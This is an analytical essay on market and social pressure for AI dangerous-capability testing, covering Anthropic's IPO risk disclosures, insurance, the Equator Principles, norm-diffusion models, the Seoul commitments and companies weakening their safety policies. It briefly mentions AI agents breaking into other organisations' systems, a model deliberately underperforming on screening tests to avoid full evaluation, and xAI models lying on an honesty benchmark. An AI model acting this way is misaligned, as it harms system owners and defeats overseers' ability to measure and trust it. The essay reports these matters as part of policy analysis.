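Shareholders of large technology companies have voted on several proposals about AI. At Microsoft in December 2023, about 21 per cent of votes supported a proposal for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. A similar proposal won about 18 per cent at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2024. Proposals that year for a report on each company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines won more support, about 37 per cent at Apple and 43 per cent at Netflix.

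None of these proposals passed, and none asked for tests of whether an AI system is dangerous. But they show that a substantial minority of shareholders will vote for more disclosure against management's advice. At Alphabet, the result understates support among shareholders other than the two founders, who hold just over half of the votes. The 18 per cent in favour is more than a third of the remaining votes.

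Anthropic's shareholders can't outvote its founders either. Its seven co-founders share 50.1 per cent of the votes on shareholder proposals, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board. The board's safety and risk committee could demand test results, but ordinary investors don't choose most of the directors who could sit on it. Google and Amazon, which own large stakes, hold non-voting shares, according to the AI commentator Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This structure protects the company from investor pressure either to skip a test or to run one.

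### What Anthropic told the stock market

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to publish a prospectus describing the main risks to its business. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. In an earlier draft, the company called models' possible awareness of evaluations "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). In the published version, Anthropic warned that it may become less able to measure how well its models' aims match human intentions, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also said it might discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

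Anthropic had good legal reasons to include these warnings. Shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus, and US courts have allowed suits against companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had happened. Securities law therefore penalises false claims about testing more heavily than a voluntary safety policy does. But the law is meant to protect investors, so a company has to disclose a failed test only if the failure matters to investors.

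Such general warnings don't help investors compare companies. Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages on risks, while that of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, has 38. Anthropic's section could be longer because of greater danger, greater candour or more cautious lawyers. Investors would learn more from a table of each company's tests, thresholds and failures.

The warnings did not deter buyers. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it was selling 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had projected. Orders came to nearly seven times the shares on offer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, about a third higher. Nobody can tell what the price would have been without the warnings, and some buyers may have valued Anthropic's frankness.

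OpenAI has given stock market investors less information because it has postponed its listing. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman called 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to go public and cited safety work. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) connects the delay with growing public fear of AI. The company now expects to list in 2027. Until then, outsiders learn about its tests mainly from documents that OpenAI chooses to publish.

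### Insurers

An insurer could charge less to companies that run the shared tests, or refuse to cover those that don't. Tomei and colleagues point to insurance against hacking, where insurers lower premiums for customers with good security and turn away those whose security is too weak.

An insurance discount alone would probably not persuade a developer to act on a failed test. Suppose an insurer sells $500 million of cover, and testing lowers the yearly chance of a full claim from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Expected claims fall from $5 million to $2.5 million a year, so the insurer can cut the yearly price by about $2.5 million. That is less than the $10 million that a delay would cost the start-up in the first section if it acted on a failed test. Refusing cover would be a stronger threat, especially if large customers bought only from insured suppliers.

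So far, insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. An insurer that excludes a risk has no financial reason to ask whether the insured company tests for it.

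Some specialist insurers offer cover for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links its cover for AI agents to a standard that includes independent testing. The standard mainly concerns failures that cost businesses money, such as leaked data and false answers. Insurers can use experience to estimate how often these failures happen, but they have no past claims for a catastrophe caused by AI.

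The potential losses may also be too large to insure. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has reason to demand tests that prevent moderate accidents but little extra reason to demand tests that prevent the worst ones.

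### Customers and cloud suppliers

A large customer can ask for tests whenever it renews a contract. Anthropic would find such a request hard to ignore from either of the two customers that, according to The New Republic, together account for about a fifth of its revenue. The magazine says they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft.

Customers are more likely to ask for tests of how a model behaves than for tests of dangerous capabilities. A bank that uses AI agents to write software suffers directly if an agent exceeds its instructions, but it gains no more than anyone else from a test of whether the model could help make a biological virus. Purchasing conditions may therefore spread behaviour tests faster.

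A customer can also push for fewer limits. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. The dispute was about permitted uses, but a government could use its purchases to put similar pressure on a company that delays a model the government wants.

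Cloud suppliers have more leverage over AI companies because a company can't train a frontier model without chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Anthropic will also pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computing power is available. At that rate, SpaceX would lose about $9.3 billion in revenue if it suspended the service for three months over a skipped test and received no payment for those months.

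Existing contracts may even discourage AI companies from delaying a release. According to Zvi, Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $250 billion in total, regardless of how much computing power it uses. If a failed test delays a model, the company still has to pay for the chips.

Some suppliers also compete with their customers. SpaceX and Google both own AI developers, and either could use a testing clause to slow a competitor. A clause that let an independent evaluator decide whether the customer had run the tests would reduce that risk.

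### The Equator Principles

The closest precedent for shared conditions on private finance is the Equator Principles, which ten banks launched in June 2003 for loans to large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. Under the principles, a bank lends only if the borrower assesses the project's environmental and social harms and plans how to manage them. An independent expert reviews the riskiest projects. The borrower's promises become part of the loan contract, so the bank can take legal action if the borrower breaks them and fails to fix the breach.

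More than 120 financial institutions eventually adopted the Equator Principles. Campaigners had made bank lending a public issue, and Citigroup, one of the founding banks, had faced protests in which customers cut up their credit cards. The banks could use the technical rules of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies, instead of writing their own. Banks also tend to share large project loans, so a bank looking for partners had a reason to prepare loans that Equator banks could accept.

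The evidence on the effects of the Equator Principles is mixed. Bert Scholtens and Lammertjan Dam found in 2007 that banks that had adopted the principles were larger and had stronger social and environmental policies than other banks, but more responsible banks may have been more willing to join. In a 2012 study of lending practices, Christopher Wright found that banks applied the principles unevenly, and outsiders often couldn't check individual loans.

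The Dakota Access oil pipeline exposed a gap in the Equator Principles, which relied largely on national law for projects in rich countries such as the United States. Many of the banks that financed the pipeline had adopted the principles, yet the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe said it had not been properly consulted. After protests in 2016 and 2017, some banks sold their share of the loan, and the 2020 version of the principles strengthened the rules on consulting Indigenous peoples. The arrangement survived the departure of four large American banks in 2024, including Citigroup, which had helped found it two decades earlier. The four banks said they would still manage the environmental and social risks of projects they financed.

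The comparison with AI is weakest on what the funder gains. A bank earns no extra interest when a mine does spectacularly well, but it may lose money if protests stop the work, so it has good reason to be cautious. A shareholder in an AI company benefits from every successful early release. Lenders to AI companies are more like the banks. Anthropic, for instance, has issued bonds, and future bond buyers could ask for a promise to run the shared tests.

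AI funders also have no equivalent of the International Finance Corporation's rules to copy. Campaigners can visit a dam and talk to the people it displaces, but they can't see when a developer skips a test. Investors would need shared tests and outside evaluators before they could adopt the banks' approach.

### Plentiful money and few suppliers

The main objection to this premise is that leading AI companies can easily raise money. Orders for Anthropic's share sale were nearly seven times the supply. If the investors behind five-sixths of those orders had refused to buy without a testing condition, the company could still have sold every share, though perhaps at a lower price. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Zvi, so it could have delayed the sale.

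The main reply is that very few funders can supply the largest sums. OpenAI raised about $110 billion in March 2026, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026). If each investor independently has an 80 per cent chance of insisting on tests, a start-up that needs one of a hundred venture funds can expect about twenty that don't insist, but a frontier company that needs three of five giant funders has only about a 6 per cent chance of finding enough that don't.

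This reply depends on the giant investors wanting tests, but testing is mostly against their interests. Amazon and Nvidia earn money when AI companies use more computing power, and Nvidia's chief executive publicly opposed the effort to create a federally supervised standards body. SoftBank may be easier to persuade, since its investment arm signed the 2023 start-up commitments.

Investors have the most influence over a company before it becomes rich, when its ability to train a first model depends on a few million dollars. But the example of Tallinn and Anthropic suggests that famous founders can find other backers even then. An investor who makes tests a condition of funding is more likely to change what unknown founders do, if the other funds they approach ask for the same tests.

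## How the practice could reach new companies

The proposal's sixth premise is that new companies follow the older ones. Whether they do depends on how a practice that a few companies have chosen becomes one that everyone expects.

### From advocates to habit

Political scientists have studied this process mostly among governments. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm into three stages. First, committed advocates persuade a few states to adopt it. It then spreads rapidly as other governments copy those states to belong and look respectable. Finally, it becomes a habit that hardly anyone discusses.

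Women's suffrage spread this way. Twenty countries adopted it between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did in the next twenty years. Before 1930, every country that gave women the vote did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some did so without such pressure. AI testing will have reached the same point when a start-up tests its models without its own staff or investors asking for it.

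According to Finnemore and Sikkink, a norm rarely spreads rapidly until about a third of states have adopted it. Which states adopt it also matters. Britain and France were critical to the campaign against landmines because they produced the mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty. For dangerousness tests, the critical companies are those that could soon build a dangerous model. A company that only resells another developer's chatbot adds little by committing to the tests.

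Clear and specific norms also tend to spread better than vague ones. People who break a norm usually feel they have to explain themselves, as the United States did when it kept its landmines in Korea. A founder who volunteers reasons for having no safety policy is therefore better evidence of a norm than a founder who has never thought about the question.

Many norms never reach the stage of rapid spread. The campaign against alcohol failed, although many of its organisers also campaigned for women's suffrage. The one-third figure is tentative, and it describes states, which rarely appear or disappear, whereas new AI companies appear all the time. If six of twelve companies test their models and eight new ones start up without testing, the share that test falls from 50 to 30 per cent, even though none has stopped testing.

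### Ten companies and a gap

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains why such a spread can stop unexpectedly. In this model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must do something before that person does it too. It is unrelated to the test thresholds in safety policies. Granovetter's example was a crowd that might riot, but the model applies to any yes-or-no choice that depends on what others do.

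Suppose there are ten companies. One adopts the tests whatever the others do, one adopts once one other company has, one adopts once two others have, and so on up to nine. The first company's adoption leads the second to adopt, then the third, until all ten have adopted. In general, each company has a threshold, which is the number of others that must adopt before it will. If n companies have adopted so far, the total at the next step is the number of companies whose threshold is n or less. The spread stops when that total no longer rises.

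If the company that needs one predecessor needed two instead, the first company would still adopt the practice, but no others would follow, because each would need at least two predecessors.

| Thresholds of the ten companies | Average threshold | Companies that adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, **2**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, **6**, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 5 |

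An outsider who saw only one company adopt testing might conclude that the other nine opposed it, although they are almost as willing to adopt it as the companies in the top row. The bottom row shows that adoption can also stop halfway.

In the middle row, one more adopter of any kind would restart the spread, so advocates should choose the company that is easiest to persuade, perhaps by paying for its first tests. In practice, the choice of company also matters, because a start-up may ignore Google's example on the grounds that Google can easily afford to test. A good first group would therefore include the companies most likely to build something dangerous and at least one small company that other small companies can copy.

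Cheaper tests also help, because they lower a company's threshold, the number of competitors that must test before it does. Suppose testing costs a company $10 million, and not testing costs it $2 million for each competitor that tests, through lost recruits and worse funding terms. The company adopts testing once five competitors have. If testing costs $6 million, it adopts after three.

Real companies are less predictable than this, which may make the spread more robust. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to gaps like these. In the middle row, two companies are waiting for a second adopter. If each has a 10 per cent chance every month of adopting anyway, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will do so within a year. The spread would then continue.

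Some companies may never adopt the practice, however many others do. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that many AI developers don't wish they could go slower, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He expected that if Anthropic withdrew from the race, they would welcome the news and recruit more easily. Peer pressure has little effect on such a company unless it needs to hire or raise money from people who disagree with it.

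### The campaigns for farm animals

In a 2023 80,000 Hours interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky compared the spread of AI standards to farm animal campaigns he had helped fund at Open Philanthropy. While many activists had been trying to persuade individuals to stop eating meat, the advocates he funded asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. He said ten protesters could be enough, because a company disliked the publicity and the change was cheap. After a few companies had agreed, the rest found it hard to refuse without looking callous. He said an AI company that refuses to test would similarly look reckless.

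More than 3,400 companies have made cage-free pledges, according to *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The cage-free share of hens rose from 10 to 46 per cent in the United States and from 42 to 64 per cent in Europe. Coefficient Giving funded the programme it describes. The pledges are also not the only cause of the increase, since California and some other states restrict the sale of eggs from caged hens.

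Karnofsky roughly estimated that companies had kept half of their pledges, or perhaps more. *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments?* describes one that failed. In 2010 the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's promised higher welfare standards for all its own-brand fresh chicken within five years, and won an award from an animal charity. Eight years later, less than 20 per cent of the chicken it sold met the higher standard, and the company dropped the promise. Campaigners criticised Sainsbury's for a while but gave up without winning a new pledge.

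Campaigns of this kind work best when a few large companies dominate the market and care about their reputation, and when the request is simple and easy to audit, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*. A few large companies do dominate the AI market and care about their reputation, but a start-up that sells software to other businesses may have little public reputation to protect.

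A simple, auditable request is the hardest condition to meet. An inspector can see whether a hen is in a cage, but the result of a capability test depends on how well the testers bring out the model's abilities, and a company may have many versions of the same model. Karnofsky therefore told Wiblin that AI was not ready for standards as exact as those for farm animals. Animal groups also made their requests more persuasive by uniting behind one standard for chickens, the Better Chicken Commitment, but AI advocates have no comparable standard yet.

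The comparison also fails when some companies refuse. If nine of ten equally large egg buyers go cage-free, 90 per cent of the hens benefit, but one AI company that skips the tests can endanger everyone. Suppose each of ten companies has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which testing would cut to 0.5 per cent. If the companies' risks are independent, the total risk is 18 per cent when none of them tests and 6 per cent when nine do. If the company that refuses is so careless that its own risk is 15 per cent, the total falls only from 29 to 19 per cent. Partial adoption still helps, as Karnofsky argues, but much less when the most dangerous company stays out.

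Some AI campaigners have copied the tactics of animal advocates. Johnston, who came from animal advocacy, said his group targeted the start-up Cognition before taking on larger companies because he thought it was making high-risk systems, was far behind on safety and was too small to ignore the pressure. Animal groups had similarly asked local restaurants to stop serving foie gras before they approached McDonald's about eggs.

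### Who followed the Seoul commitments

Governments tried to establish the practice at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

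By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*:

| | Among the twelve | Not among the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Joined later | Magic, NVIDIA | 01.AI, MiniMax |

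Twelve of twenty is 60 per cent, which is well above one third and close to Karnofsky's estimate for the cage-free pledges, although publishing a document costs much less than replacing barns. But all twelve companies had signed the commitments, so the list is not evidence that the practice had spread to companies that hadn't. The deadline may have mattered more than imitation, since Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their policies in the month of the Paris summit. The best evidence that new companies can follow is xAI, which signed about a year after Elon Musk founded it.

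Policies published in 2026 are harder to interpret, because companies may only be obeying a California law that has required large frontier developers to publish them since January. The voluntary agreements of 2026 have mostly involved the same companies as before. All six companies that signed the White House Accord in September (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) were already among the twelve. The November declaration on common technical standards reached a little further, because Mistral also signed it.

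### New, Chinese and open-weight developers

Three well-known start-ups were missing from the December 2025 list. One was Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. The company said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. A norm that requires tests only before a public release would not apply to the company until it had built its most dangerous system, so the tests would have to start during training.

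Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company promised to prevent misuse of its models and to share its safety methods, but these promises are much less specific than a threshold. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers further train models that other developers have published. A customer could use it to make a model more dangerous than the version its developer tested, so a norm would also have to specify who tests the modified model.

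Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build models that anyone can download. It said it would evaluate the models' abilities and risks before release. By then Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines had also raised at least $2 billion each. All three companies raised this money without publishing a set of thresholds, which is evidence that new companies don't need one to attract investors. But the evidence is limited because none of the three had released a frontier model, and investors may expect a policy only at that stage.

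Three Chinese developers (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) joined the Seoul commitments, but none was among the twelve. A Chinese industry alliance drew up a parallel set of commitments on safety teams, adversarial testing and transparency, which seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed in December 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. The laboratory then tested recent models from several countries and reported that none had crossed a red line. Risk thresholds are therefore in use in China, even though companies there had not published policies in the Western format.

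The timing of safety tests matters for downloadable (open-weight) models. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 and published detailed safety tests in the journal *Nature* that September. Those tests were useful to researchers, but if they had revealed a serious danger, DeepSeek could not have recalled the copies people already had.

Adopting the tests is also a heavier burden for open-weight developers. If a closed model fails a capability test, its developer can add filters and still sell it. Users of an open model can remove such protections, so its developer may have to remove the dangerous ability itself or cancel the release. OpenAI faced this problem before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of OpenAI's High capability level. A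 start-up could use the same method at a smaller scale.

### Public grades

A scorecard can make companies easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all received grades in the D range. The panel gave these grades before agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

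A job candidate can understand a grade without reading hundreds of pages, and a company can see what its competitors did to score better. In the July 2025 edition, for example, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, which its competitors could easily copy. DeepSeek and Zhipu received an F in that edition, and both had improved by December. But the institute had also changed some of its criteria, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to the grades.

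The index puts little pressure on start-ups, because it covers only large developers. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI received no grade in December 2025. A simpler register could include every company that has raised more than, say, $100 million. It would record whether each company has published thresholds, run the shared tests and let an outsider check the results. It would give less detail about each company than the index does, but an investor could consult it before funding a start-up.

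A grade might also favor a company with a detailed policy and weak tests over one that tests carefully but writes little. This risk is greater for a small company, where one person may do both the testing and the writing.

### What testing would cost a start-up

A small company can start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only if the model does well enough to cause concern. The costs below are rough assumptions, apart from two figures from earlier examples: the size of the laboratory trial with novices and the $168 median cost of a run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest hacking test.

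| Stage | When the company needs it | What it includes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | For every new model | Public question sets and short hacking puzzles | $10,000 |
| Full capability tests | If screening shows a worrying ability | 300 long runs, and three specialists for 20 days at $1,500 a day each | $140,000 |
| Laboratory trial | If the model does well on the biology tests | 153 novices for up to 156 hours each at $25 an hour, and as much again for the laboratory and its staff | $1.2 million |

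All three stages together cost about $1.35 million. That is 2.7 per cent of a start-up's $50 million budget, but about 0.01 per cent of a larger company's $10 billion annual spending. If one model in five needs the full capability tests and one in twenty needs the trial, the average cost per model falls to about $98,000, or 0.2 per cent of the start-up's budget.

The start-up can decide whether it needs the expensive full tests by comparing its model with an older one that has already passed them. Suppose the older model scored 40 per cent on a set of virology questions and 30 per cent on a set of hacking puzzles. If the new model scores 35 and 28 per cent, the company can reasonably skip the full tests. If it scores 55 and 28 per cent, the company should run the full biology tests but can skip the hacking ones. The comparison is unreliable if the screening questions are poor, and a model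 that deliberately underperforms on them could avoid the full tests.

The delay caused by testing may cost a start-up more than the tests themselves. If each month of delay costs $5 million, as in the first section's example, twenty working days of tests add nearly $5 million unless other work continues in the meantime. The start-up can save time by testing an unfinished version of the model while it prepares the product, then repeating the screening on the final version. Free software for running the tests, such as AISI's Inspect, also helps.

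Start-ups that build on the same open model could also jointly fund a laboratory trial of that model. If ten split the cost, each would pay $120,000, but each would still have to check whether its own additional training had made the model more dangerous.

### Lighter duties for weaker models

Critics such as Cohere's Aidan Gomez say that shared safety rules protect the companies that write them. This criticism is most convincing when a rule prescribes how a company is organised. The White House Accord calls for an internal verification team, an outside auditor and a board committee. Its signatories already had much of this, while a company with thirty staff would have to create it from scratch, even if its model could not do anything dangerous.

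Tests triggered by a model's ability are fairer to small companies, because a company pays for the expensive stages only when its model might be dangerous. They also cover a small company that builds a very capable model cheaply, which an exemption based on staff or revenue would excuse from testing. A large company with a weak model would skip the expensive stages, just as a start-up with a weak model would.

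How much testing weaker developers can safely skip depends on how quickly they catch up. If ten large companies each had a 20 per cent chance of building a dangerous model this year, and ninety small ones each had a 0.1 per cent chance, the small companies would account for about 4 per cent of the expected dangerous models. Running all three stages at every small company would cost about $120 million, compared with $0.9 million for screening alone, so it makes sense to require only screening until a model gives cause for concern.

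If better methods and cheaper chips raise each small company's chance of producing a dangerous model to 2 per cent, small companies would account for 47 per cent of the expected dangerous models, and exempting them completely would leave those models untested. If every company still has to do the $10,000 screening, nobody needs to predict when that will happen, because the results would show when small companies' models begin to need the full tests.

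## Whether a voluntary practice holds when it is costly

The proposal's seventh premise is that companies will keep acting on test results even when it costs them money. A company loses little by supporting a test that its models pass. Acting on the results is harder when a model fails and a competitor has a similar product ready to sell.

### Two companies and a failed test

Suppose companies A and B have each built a model that failed its dangerousness test. Releasing the model anyway earns a company $3 billion, but each release also costs both companies $2 billion, because accidents and public anger hurt the whole industry. If only A releases, A gains $1 billion and B loses $2 billion. If both release, each earns $3 billion and loses $4 billion, for a net loss of $1 billion.

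| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −2, B gets 1 |
| A releases | A gets 1, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. If B releases, A gets −1 by releasing and −2 by holding back. Releasing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. But if both release, each gets −1, when each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises because A's release does damage worth 4, and A bears only half of it.

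Soft pressure from staff and investors, such as lost recruits and worse funding terms, can change the outcome. A company gains 1 by releasing, so it does better to hold back if the penalty exceeds 1. With a penalty of 1.5, A gets −0.5 if it releases alone, compared with 0 if neither company releases. If B releases, A gets −2.5 by also releasing and −2 by holding back. The penalty can be smaller than the revenue of 3 and the total damage of 4, but it has to grow with the revenue. If a release earns 6, the penalty has to exceed 4.

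### Doubt, secrecy and repeated releases

The example assumes that both companies trust the test. If A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its result is a false alarm, its expected loss from a release falls from 2 to 1. Its gain from releasing then rises to 2, and a penalty of 1.5 no longer deters it. Staff who share the doubt may also put less pressure on the company.

Secrecy weakens the penalty too. If staff and investors have a 60 per cent chance of learning that the model failed, the expected value of a penalty of 1.5 is only 0.9, and A releases the model. The chance would have to be above two-thirds to deter A. A company can also use a failed model for its own research, without a release that outsiders could notice.

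Adding companies makes the outcome worse without changing any one company's incentive. With ten companies, each still gains 1 by releasing, but if all ten release, each earns 3 and loses 20.

Companies release new models every few months, and this repetition can help a voluntary practice hold. Suppose A and B each hold back until one of them releases, after which both release in every round. If A releases first, it gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. If A values each round 60 per cent as much as the one before, the later losses add up to 1.5, so it holds back even without a penalty from staff or investors. At 40 per cent, they add up to 0.67, so it releases. A company that expects one breakthrough to decide the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

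Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the prisoner's dilemma explains almost nothing about AI risk, because too many developers do not want to slow down. In the example, a company that thinks its release will do no damage expects to gain 3, so only a penalty above 3 would stop it. It would also refuse an agreement under which both companies hold back, because it would give up 3 for what it sees as no benefit. Karnofsky granted, however, that if the leading companies were going ahead only because of one another, that "should be a solvable problem".

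### Exceptions for when a competitor goes first

An escape clause lets a company set aside its own rule when a competitor does what the rule forbids. The case for one is clearest when a second release adds no damage, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can already use the first. Once B has released, A would protect no one by holding back, and would give up the 3 it could earn by releasing too.

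In the 2023 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky suggested building such an exception into the standard. A company could train or release a dangerous system if it showed either that the system was safe or that someone else was going to build one. He also considered letting the company proceed once a competitor came within an order of magnitude. If that means a tenth of the training compute, and the competitor quadruples its compute every year, the exception would apply about 20 months before the competitor caught up.

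Wiblin objected that the craziest developers could then lead everyone else "down the garden path". Karnofsky asked what the alternative was. He found it hard to see how the standard could do harm if careful companies have to wait until a competitor has caught up. If they can go ahead earlier, the standard might speed up development a little, and someone has to judge whether that is better than slowing down only the careful companies.

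METR's original materials on if-then policies included a similar exception. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, told 80,000 Hours that the materials let a company continue if its competitors were going ahead with equally capable models and equally weak protections, as long as it was open about doing so. He said that he and METR meant the policies to push companies to prepare protections in time, embarrass those that failed, and give regulators something to copy, not to work mainly through one company stopping alone.

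In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause, which says it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

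How much the clause permits depends on how strictly OpenAI applies those conditions. Suppose OpenAI's protections stop 99 per cent of attacks and a competitor releases a similar model whose protections stop 90 per cent. If OpenAI then weakened its protections to stop only 91 per cent, they would still be better than the competitor's, but nine times as many attacks would get through as before. The condition about overall risk ought to rule that out, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its safety group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

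### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy went further than OpenAI's by committing the company to pause if a model reached a certain ability before the matching protections were ready. The version it released in February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had explained his reasons to 80,000 Hours seven months earlier. He thought that if Anthropic paused while others went ahead, it would give up its place at the frontier and might not reduce the risk by much. He also thought some of the promised protections made little sense. For example, companies had promised strong security partly to stop a lone terrorist from stealing a model, but anyone able to steal, retrain and run one would probably have an easier way to build a weapon.

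He still wanted ambitious promises, as long as companies could keep them. After Anthropic adopted its first policy, its security team said it could not meet the requirements without more staff, and the team got the extra people. The company also prioritised its protections against jailbreaks because the policy required them. A promise that amounts to stopping work doesn't give a team requirements like these to work towards.

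Karnofsky's other reason concerns the tests themselves. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as writing that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave *Time* a more direct explanation, saying that the company couldn't make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

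Gallagher works with the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She argues that Anthropic's pledge failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and that companies that write their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. She points out that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They thought the investors and computing providers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns.

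The two sides agree that a company will not readily stop alone, but disagree about what this implies. Karnofsky argues that a promise a company would not keep is worse than none, because it tempts staff to misread results. Suppose the threshold in a laboratory trial is 15 per cent and the result is 16. Managers have a strong reason to look for faults in the trial if crossing the threshold means halting development, and less reason if they only have to publish the result. But a company could also remove the temptation without dropping its pledge, by letting an outside evaluator decide whether the model has failed.

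They also disagree about what one company would achieve by pausing alone. Karnofsky said that if he ran a company with a model that might be dangerous, he would ask whether announcing a pause would make the world take the risk seriously or just bring ridicule. He called this an inherently difficult political judgement. Nobody knows the answer, because Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to decide whether to pause over a model.

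In 2022 Karnofsky expected that a company would find it hard to go back on a commitment once it had made one. Anthropic went back on its commitment after about two and a half years, and when it sold shares that November it still received far more orders than it could fill. Staff and investors may have disliked the change, but they did not penalize the company heavily for it.

### Rules that turn out not to apply

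A company can also keep its rule but decide that the rule does not cover a particular model. Gallagher describes three such cases, one of which involves xAI. In August 2025 xAI published a policy under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49 per cent of the time.

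OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model at the High level in cybersecurity. Gallagher read OpenAI's policy at the time as requiring protections against such a model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the protections were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

The third case involves Google, which had promised to run new evaluations whenever a model's performance improved materially. That February it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update. It later said that it had run additional evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

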